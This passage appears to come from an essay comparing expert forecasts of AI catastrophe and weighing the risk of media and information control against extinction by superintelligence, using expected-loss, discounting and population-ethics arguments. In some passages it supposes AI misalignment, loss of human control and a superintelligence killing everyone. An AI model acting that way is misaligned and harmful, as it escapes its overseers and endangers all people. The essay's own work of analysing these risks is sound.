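Misalignment had its own category. Its figure fell by 8 points to 9 per cent with mitigation, so it was about 17 per cent under business as usual. That is higher than the figure for false information, yet false information was among the study's five most severe risks and misalignment was not. Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks by average severity on a scale from 1 to 5, which also counts harm short of a catastrophe. The top five averages ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49, so small changes in the answers could have reordered them.

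The 95 per cent intervals show roughly how much each average might change with a similar panel of experts. The interval for power centralization contains every other estimate in the table, so the figures do not support a strict order. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two risks are equally likely either. Testing that would require an interval for the difference between them. The intervals also can't show whether the experts as a group are right.

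Power centralization stayed above 10 per cent even with mitigation. One panellist explained that the companies developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, which makes the process hard to reverse by technical means. But the study didn't specify the mitigating policies, so the experts may have imagined very different ones. The drops are therefore weak evidence of which danger would be easiest to reduce.

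In a separate vote, every expert saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that worried them most for the next five years.

| Risk from AI | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

According to PPC Land, which mislabels some of the other results of this vote, 18 per cent chose misalignment.

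The result of the vote depends on how the researchers divided the dangers. "Disinformation and influence" means people using AI for propaganda, censorship or surveillance, while "loss of consensus reality" means that personalised falsehoods leave people without shared facts. If the study had merged the two, between 22.1 and 43.7 per cent of experts would have chosen the combined category, depending on how many picked both. That category could easily have come first, but merging misalignment with dangerous capabilities might also have put the fear of losing control first.

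### What the panel counted as a catastrophe

The experts used a scale that covers ten kinds of harm. These are its three highest levels for three of them:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Democratic institutions break down and authoritarians take over |
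| Catastrophic | More than 1 million, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Democracy collapses worldwide, or authoritarian rule becomes locked in |

A single country becoming a dictatorship would be severe on this scale, and Orbán's Hungary, where the opposition could still win an election, would probably rank lower. Global lock-in, extinction and a loss of $100 billion all share the top level. Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels may not match across columns, and that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

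The financial threshold for catastrophe is the easiest to reach. One panellist noted that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society were flourishing. In a comment on false information, a panellist put the threshold at $20 billion, rather than the published $100 billion, and argued that scams had already passed it. So when the panel gave misalignment about a 17 per cent chance of catastrophe, some experts may have been thinking of extinction and others of an expensive accident.

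The study also covers only harm that involves AI. Its "false information" is what AI systems spread inadvertently, so the study does not count a television owner ordering a newsroom to drop a story. Using AI to censor or persuade would count as disinformation and influence, and power that came from owning the AI would count as power centralization. The 18.0 per cent is therefore evidence about the owners of AI companies, and about media owners only if they also own AI companies.

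Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, summarised the study, which he had helped to run. In response, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of danger instead of just AI. He suggested that if they would hardly change, AI might have become involved in everything without increasing the risks. The experts were not asked to imagine a world without AI, so the study cannot settle the question.

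The risks also can't be added together, because their categories overlap. An AI-designed virus, for instance, could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If these were independent, the chance of one or more catastrophes would be at least 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or about 85 per cent. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against this calculation because of the overlap.

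### Forecasts of mass death and extinction

Estimates are far lower when only deaths count and the threshold is high. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, exchanged arguments and then gave probabilities. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years. These are the median answers for AI:

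| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts thought a catastrophe was 34 times as likely by 2100 as by 2030, and four times as likely as extinction. The estimates also depended on who was asked, since the experts thought extinction was eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Yet both groups named AI as a priority for additional resources.

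Saeri and colleagues attribute the gap between their figures and the tournament's partly to the death threshold, which was 800 times higher in the tournament. The type of average must also matter. Their figures are means and the tournament's are medians, and a few very high answers can raise a mean a lot without changing the median.

A 2023 survey of AI researchers shows how large that difference can be. Respondents gave a median chance of 5 per cent, and a mean of 16.2 per cent, that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". For the next 100 years alone, the mean was 14.4 per cent, according to Grey and Segerie. A newspaper could accurately report the researchers' estimate as one in twenty, using the median, or one in six, using the mean.

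*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the audience at a Harvard event was asked a similar question beforehand, the median answer was in the range from 40 to 60 per cent. The wording and answer options were slightly different, AI had advanced in the meantime, and the audience had chosen to come. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of this self-selection in their own panel. Of the 826 experts whose invitations they could track, only 163 completed the survey, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Each expert also rated the risks in their own field, which they may take more seriously than outsiders do.

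Individual estimates run from nearly zero to the 99.9 per cent given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, partly because people define doom differently. Grey and Segerie list Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, at 46 per cent. That was his 2023 estimate of the chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post, he put the chance that most people would die in that period at 20 per cent. Only the larger figure would include a permanent tyranny that most people survived.

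The tournament's organisers checked its short-range predictions in 2025 and found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance, and AI experts 8.6 per cent, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. Participants who had predicted the near future more accurately did not hold noticeably different views on extinction, so the check gave little reason to prefer either the superforecasters' low long-range estimates or the experts' figures. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction more than quadrupled when the question assumed that AI matching or transforming human work would arrive by 2070.

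The Delphi panel's answers are also getting old. In late 2025 one panellist thought it a conservative forecast that models would reliably complete tasks that take an engineer 40 to 80 hours by 2030. By November 2026 the best public models already had a time horizon of up to 27 hours, though they don't necessarily complete tasks of that length reliably. An expert answering today would probably expect dangerous capabilities sooner, but might also have seen better safeguards.

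In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned, and had them argue for two months. At the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's was 20 per cent. The groups were closer when asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics then said 30 per cent and the concerned group 40. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when AI might do such harm and which outcomes should count.

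The forecasts can show how seriously people take extinction by AI, but nobody in these exercises made a matching estimate of the chance that information control would lead to 800 million deaths or human extinction.

### Two years or ten?

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* contains the best-known ranking that includes both information and AI risks. More than 1,300 leaders and experts judged how severe 33 risks were likely to be over two years and over ten.

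| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 30 | 5 |

Misinformation ranks above AI in both lists, but its lead shrinks from 28 places in the two-year list to one in the longer-term list. AI rises further between the two lists than any other risk. The World Economic Forum thinks respondents either saw harm from AI as still distant or counted it under nearer dangers, such as war and misinformation. If they counted it under other dangers, AI's low two-year rank is weak evidence of how dangerous they thought it was.

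These are ranks, so the gap between fourth and fifth place could be large or negligible. The categories also match the two risks only loosely. Misinformation can come from foreign governments or anonymous users as well as from a small group of owners. Adverse outcomes of AI include lost jobs, so a respondent who ranked AI fifth over ten years may not have considered extinction.

The Forum's respondents ranked misinformation far above AI as a risk over two years, while the Delphi panel thought misalignment more likely than false information to cause a catastrophe within five years. Business leaders and AI specialists may disagree, but they also answered different questions about different periods. To find out how much each difference matters, researchers would have to give both groups the same questionnaire.

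Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 members of the public in each of five countries in June 2025, and respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health, unemployment and other problems. Yet in various polls, around 60 per cent of respondents said they were concerned about losing control of AI when asked about it directly. People did not have to choose between dangers in those polls or in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

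## How should a likelier but smaller harm be weighed against extinction?

Expected loss is the usual way to compare a likely harm with a less likely but larger one. It is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. A 10 per cent chance of losing £1,000 and a 1 per cent chance of losing £10,000 both have an expected loss of £100.

Nobody has reliable figures for either risk, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that over the next 30 years there is a 25 per cent chance that information control causes a disaster that kills 40 million people, close to the higher estimates of the death toll in China's Great Leap famine. Suppose also that there is a 0.1 per cent chance that a superintelligence kills all 8 billion people, and that if it doesn't, another 100 billion people will be born. That many births would take about 770 years at today's rate of roughly 130 million a year.

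| | Information control | Extinction by superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 30 years | 25% | 0.1% |
| Deaths among people now alive | 40 million | 8 billion |
| Expected loss, counting only people now alive | 10 million lives | 8 million lives |
| Future people who never live | None | 100 billion |
| Expected loss, counting future people equally | 10 million lives | 108 million lives |

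Information control is the greater risk if only people now alive count, but extinction outweighs it by more than ten to one if future people count equally. The example assumes that humanity would recover from the smaller disaster, so no future generations would be lost.

### Parfit's two wars

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least a billion years, so killing the last 1 per cent would also prevent nearly all of the history that humanity could have had.

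Parfit was right about how most people compare extinction with a smaller catastrophe. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment with 1,251 members of the British public, in which some participants compared no catastrophe, one that kills 80 per cent of people and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter of them thought the difference between 80 per cent dying and everyone dying was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying. People who rank extinction far above every other disaster therefore can't assume that the public agrees, though this result doesn't show that Parfit's own judgement was wrong.

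In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom estimates how many future lives extinction would prevent. If the Earth supports a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives for about a century, there will be 10<sup>16</sup> more lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. He therefore proposes a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He intends it for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, and accepts that morality has other aims.

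His calculation assumes that most lives are good, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it doesn't matter when a life takes place. People who reject these assumptions may still have reasons to put extinction first. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks we owe some loyalty to humanity's future as a shared project that includes science, art and the search for a better society. Toby Ord also gives several moral arguments in *The Precipice*. Arguments like Adams's explain why extinction would be worse than the sum of the deaths, but we can't use them to work out how many deaths from famine or war we should accept to make extinction slightly less likely.

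### Do people who never live count?

On a person-affecting view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, considers the third child she could have had but didn't. That child doesn't exist to miss anything, so it is hard to see whom her choice could have harmed. If the same is true of the 100 billion future people in the example, their absence adds nothing to the loss. The 8 billion deaths would still be terrible, but information control would be the greater risk.

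The essay *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good* presents the opposite view by imagining a crowd of everyone who exists or ever could exist. More than 99.999 per cent of them are only potential people. Someone alive today could either prevent up to 10,000 deaths or lower the risk of extinction by one chance in 100 million, which would help about 100 million members of the crowd. A defender of the person-affecting view can answer that potential people don't exist to stand in a crowd, and that whether we owe them anything is the question in dispute.

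There are positions in between. If a future life counts for a fraction *w* of a present one, extinction ranks first in the example when

0.1% × (8 billion + *w* × 100 billion) > 10 million,

which means when *w* is above 0.02. A person could think that existing people matter forty times as much as future ones and still rank extinction first.

The person-affecting view also makes permanent tyranny look less serious. Over several generations, a tyranny would change who meets whom, and therefore which children are born. Someone born under it in 300 years would not have existed in a free world. If her life is still worth living, it is hard to claim the tyranny made her worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Anyone who uses the person-affecting view to dismiss the loss of future generations through extinction therefore has to explain why the harm a permanent tyranny does to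 future generations should count.

Discounting gives people less weight the further in the future they live. Economists often discount benefits by several per cent for each year of delay. At 1 per cent a year, a life 500 years from now counts for about 1/145 of a life today. One reason to discount is that the benefit may never arrive. Another is pure time preference, the view that later benefits matter less simply because they are later. Many philosophers find this view hard to justify.

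Even so, extinction ranks first in the example at an ordinary discount rate. At 1 per cent a year, all future births count as much as about 13 billion present lives, and the expected loss from extinction is 21 million lives. Information control ranks first only if the rate is above about 6.5 per cent.

### If something else would destroy us anyway

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that future people count but disputes Bostrom's conclusion. He argues that if humanity faces a high risk of extinction in every century, preventing extinction in this one gains us less than it seems, because another disaster will probably come soon.

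Thorstad starts with a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

The future is worth only four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but 999 if it is 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f*. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving is worth *v*/*r*, the value of this century plus the expected value of those that follow. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r*, or *fv*. Because the risk *r* cancels out, halving the risk from 20 to 10 per cent is worth as much as halving it from 2 to 1 per cent. Both gain half a century's value. On this model, a person who thinks extinction is very likely has no more reason to reduce the risk by a given fraction than one who thinks it unlikely.

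The result is less modest if later centuries are better or safer. Ord and others believe that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which new technology makes the risk high until people learn to manage it. Thorstad calculates how much a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk would be worth if the risk is 20 per cent per century during the dangerous period and much lower afterwards. The values are in centuries of human life:

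| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Reducing the risk of extinction now has high value only if the danger ends soon and the risk afterwards is tiny. Thorstad compares two people who could expect long and happy lives if they survived a period of danger. One has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend, and should do a great deal to survive until Monday. The other faces the same daily risk for a year. She will almost certainly die within the year whatever she does, so she might as well enjoy the time she has.

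He doubts that the danger will end soon. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but not from a superintelligence able to reach Mars, and he finds no good reason to expect a sudden growth in human wisdom. For lack of space, he does not discuss whether AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single controller capable of preventing other disasters. That omission matters here because the same arrangement could also make a tyranny permanent.

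*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that Thorstad's conclusion requires near-certainty that humanity will never become very safe. In the table, a 10 per cent cut in risk is worth 160 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01 per cent. A 1 per cent chance of that future still adds 1.6 centuries to the expected value of the cut, which is worth only 0.1 centuries in the simple model. Thorstad can answer that even 1 per cent is too high, and neither side has evidence that would settle the question.

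In the example, extinction remains the larger expected loss even in Thorstad's pessimistic case. Four more centuries at today's birth rate would add 52 billion people. With the 8 billion alive now, the expected loss is 60 million lives, six times the loss from information control. Thorstad's argument is a strong objection to Bostrom's estimate of ten million billion lives, but extinction can rank first even if there would be far fewer future people.

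### Tiny chances of vast losses

Bostrom also gives a much larger estimate of at least 10<sup>52</sup> lives of ordinary length, which assumes that future minds could run on computers. Even if this estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth far more than definitely saving a billion people. Many readers take this as a sign that the argument has gone wrong. Philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean letting a minute chance of an enormous gain override everything else.

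One way to avoid fanaticism is to hold that the value of the future has an upper limit. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi describe a future in which 100 billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives. They share the common-sense intuition that it would be wrong to trade a guarantee of that future for a gamble with a 0.1 per cent chance of an even better one and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. If value has a limit, some chances are too small to justify a given sacrifice, however large the numbers involved. Extinction would still be a very great loss, because it would rule out that happy future as well as any better one.

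A 0.1 per cent chance is also large enough to take seriously, since people insure their houses against fires that are about as unlikely. One researcher may have only a minute effect on the risk, but the same is true of one campaigner trying to change who owns the press. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. If he is right, the case for preventing extinction does not depend on tiny probabilities.

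Very low estimates of a risk deserve distrust as well. Bostrom points out that a hidden mistake in the analysis may be more likely than the danger itself. Suppose an argument puts the chance of extinction at one in a million, but the argument has a 1 per cent chance of being flawed, and the chance of extinction is 5 per cent if it is. The overall chance is then about 0.05 per cent, 500 times the original estimate. The same correction applies to the claim that a captured press could never lead to permanent tyranny.

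### Counting only people now alive

Extinction can rank first even if only people alive today count. The expected loss from information control in the example is 10 million lives, or 0.125 per cent of the world's 8 billion people, so anyone who thinks extinction within 30 years is likelier than that should rank it first. In 2022, the median forecasts of extinction by 2100 from superforecasters and AI experts were both above this level, though they cover a much longer period, by the end of which most people now alive will have died of other causes. Thorstad also accepts that some efforts to prevent extinction may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today.

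But the example understates the harm from information control, because it counts only deaths. Living under a corrupt or frightening government also makes people's lives worse. Suppose the same disaster makes life a tenth worse for 2 billion people for 30 years. That is equivalent to losing 6 billion years of life. If the average death takes away 40 years, it is as bad as 150 million deaths. Multiplying by the 25 per cent chance adds 37.5 million to the expected loss, for a total of 47.5 million. Extinction would then rank first only if its chance were above about 0.6 per cent.

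This calculation depends heavily on the figure of one tenth, and there is no agreed way to measure it. An imprisoned journalist loses far more than a tenth, while a farmer who never follows politics may notice little difference.

### Information control as a cause of extinction

So far the example has treated the two risks as separate. If information control is a risk factor, part of the danger from superintelligence belongs to both. Let X be extinction by superintelligence, and let C be a situation in which governments or a few owners control most of the news and platform use in the countries that lead in AI. Then

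P(X) = P(X|C)P(C) + P(X|not C)P(not C).

P(X|C) is the probability of extinction if C holds. If someone could remove C and leave everything else as it was, the probability of extinction would fall to P(X|not C). The reduction is

P(C) × [P(X|C) − P(X|not C)].

To continue the example, suppose that there is a 40 per cent chance of C, and that the probability of extinction is 0.13 per cent with C and 0.08 per cent without it. The total probability of extinction is 0.4 × 0.13 + 0.6 × 0.08, or 0.1 per cent, as before. Removing C would lower it by one fifth, to 0.08 per cent.

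That reduction saves 1.6 million lives in expectation if only people now alive count, and 21.6 million if future people count too. The larger figure is more than twice the 10 million from the direct harm, so someone who cares about future generations might fear a captured press mainly for its effect on AI policy. But the 108 million in the first table already includes these 21.6 million lives, so adding them to it would count them twice.

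The formula measures the benefit of removing C only if C causes the extra risk. Weak courts, for example, might allow both a captured press and careless AI companies, and freeing the press would not repair the courts. C might also make extinction less likely, for instance if a government that controlled the news could stop dangerous research without public opposition. *Existential risk factor* uses the term "security factor" for conditions that lower the risk. The causal routes from a captured press to extinction remain hypothetical, so it is uncertain whether C raises or lowers the risk.

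In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord argues that people can compare risk factors directly with risks, because both add percentage points to the same total risk. He thinks war between great powers, his main example, adds far more than asteroids do, although an asteroid could kill everyone directly. Contributions from different factors can overlap, so they don't simply add up. If captured media raise the risk partly by making war more likely, preventing war would also remove some of the media's contribution.

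Ord is also sceptical of arguments that need two separate disasters to coincide. If the two are independent and each has a 1 per cent chance, both will happen in only 1 in 10,000 cases. A risk factor matters most when it makes an already large risk somewhat worse.

### When tyranny belongs beside extinction

During the Cold War, people argued about whether Soviet domination would be worse than nuclear war, a choice known as "red or dead". McMahan (1986) called this comparison too narrow, partly because it left out what a nuclear war would do to future generations. The Soviet Union collapsed five years later, so anyone who had accepted a high risk of nuclear war because they expected Soviet rule to last forever would have made a terrible mistake.

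A truly permanent tyranny would be different. Bostrom divides existential risks into four classes, only one of which is extinction. In another, flawed realisation, humanity survives and develops very advanced technology but can achieve only a small part of what it might have. He regards this as comparable to extinction because the loss recurs in every generation.

A permanent global tyranny could have an enormous expected loss even if it killed nobody. If it removed 90 per cent of the value from the lives of the 100 billion future people in the example, the loss would equal 90 billion lives. A 0.1 per cent chance of that is as bad as 90 million expected deaths. The loss is so large because the tyranny would be permanent, and permanence is much less likely without advanced AI to replace the people a ruler now depends on.

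MacAskill and Assadi go further and argue that a permanent loss can be worth preventing even if it is too small to count as existential. They imagine that advanced bioweapons create a 1 per cent risk of extinction. A strong world government could remove this risk, but it would also make society permanently more authoritarian and reduce the value of the future by 5 per cent. Under Maxipok, the government is the better choice because it makes extinction less likely.

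They divide the effect of any action into two parts. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. With subscript *b* for doing nothing and *x* for the action, the change in expected value is

(*P<sub>x</sub>* − *P<sub>b</sub>*)*K<sub>b</sub>* + *P<sub>x</sub>*(*K<sub>x</sub>* − *K<sub>b</sub>*).

If a future without the world government is worth 1, creating the government gains (1 − 0.99) × 1, or 0.01, from the lower risk of extinction. It loses 1 × (1 − 0.95), or 0.05, because the future is less free. The world government therefore lowers expected value by 0.04.

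Bostrom defends maxipok by arguing that it works best when most plausible futures are either very good or very bad, and that many reasonably good civilisations might improve until they are close to the best possible. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a dictator who never died could keep society at almost any level of value, and might never want to improve it. If so, a mild but permanent oligarchy could matter as much as a considerable chance of extinction.

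The next table shows which inputs determine the ranking. It starts from the version of the example in which future people count equally and extinction ranks first, then changes one input at a time.

| Input | Value in the example | Information control ranks first if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction | 0.1% | Below about 0.009% |
| Weight of a future life compared with a present one | 1 | Below 0.02 |
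| Number of future people | 100 billion | Below 2 billion |
| Annual discount rate | 0% | Above about 6.5% |
| Expected deaths from information control | 10 million | Above 108 million |
| Chance that information control leads to a permanent tyranny that removes 90% of the future's value | 0% | Above about 0.11% |

Most of these inputs would have to change a great deal, but the chance of permanent tyranny only has to be slightly higher than the chance of extinction. Someone who counts future generations and still ranks information control first should therefore focus on arguing that it could lead to permanent tyranny, more than on the harm that captured media do in a single decade.

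### Where the next dollar should go

A smaller risk can be the better one to work on. Heart disease kills far more people than some rare infections, but a cheap vaccine against one of those infections might save more lives per dollar than further work on heart disease. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits the value of an extra dollar or worker into three factors. Scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability, which the framework calls solvability, is the share of the problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the resources devoted to it. Neglectedness is greater when those resources are small, because an extra million dollars then increases them by a larger percentage.

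The next table adds invented figures for tractability and spending to the original example.

| | Information control | Extinction by superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Scale, counting future people | 10 million lives | 108 million lives |
| Share solved by doubling the spending | 5% | 1% |
| Current annual spending | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Lives saved per extra $1 million, averaged over the doubling | 5,000 | 1,080 |

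In this case, extinction is the larger risk by more than ten to one, but an extra dollar does almost five times as much good against information control. That advantage would shrink as spending grew, because donors and governments tend to take the best opportunities first. The framework assumes that returns usually diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of spending solves about the same share of the problem. On that assumption, extra money should go to work on information control first, until spending on it reaches about $460 million and the two causes become equally good uses of money. After that, about a third of new money should go to information control and two thirds to preventing extinction.

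Other figures could easily reverse the order. The order also depends on how the problems are defined, since narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. Comparing "information control" as a whole with one promising method of auditing AI would be as misleading as comparing global health with malaria. The framework also makes moral judgements when it compares the scale of different harms. It treats a 1 per cent reduction in the risk of extinction as equal to saving a billion years of healthy life every year, and 80,000 Hours calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain.

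*Against neglectedness* objects that work on some problems brings most of its benefit only when the problem is almost completely solved. An agreement not to build superintelligence might achieve little until the last major developer signed it. The average value of each step would then be a poor guide to the value of the next. Work on press freedom may depend less on near-complete success, because in Peru a single independent cable channel was enough to expose Montesinos.

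80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* suggests how these considerations might apply to a risk factor such as war. The problem is very large, but thousands of people in governments, universities and think tanks already work on it, and reducing it seems very difficult. According to the profile, there are better opportunities in narrower work, such as combining expertise in geopolitics and AI. Similarly, many journalists, regulators and campaigners already defend press freedom, so a newcomer might do more by studying how owners can slant chatbots or hide loyalties in AI systems. Ord fears that the idea of risk factors could otherwise encourage people to continue popular, general work and call it preventing extinction.

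He recommends treating the world's attention as a portfolio and asking what small change would improve it most. The best change also depends on who is making it. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median, enough to outweigh most of the differences in these tables. A competition lawyer could reasonably spend her career on media mergers even if she thinks superintelligence is the greater danger.
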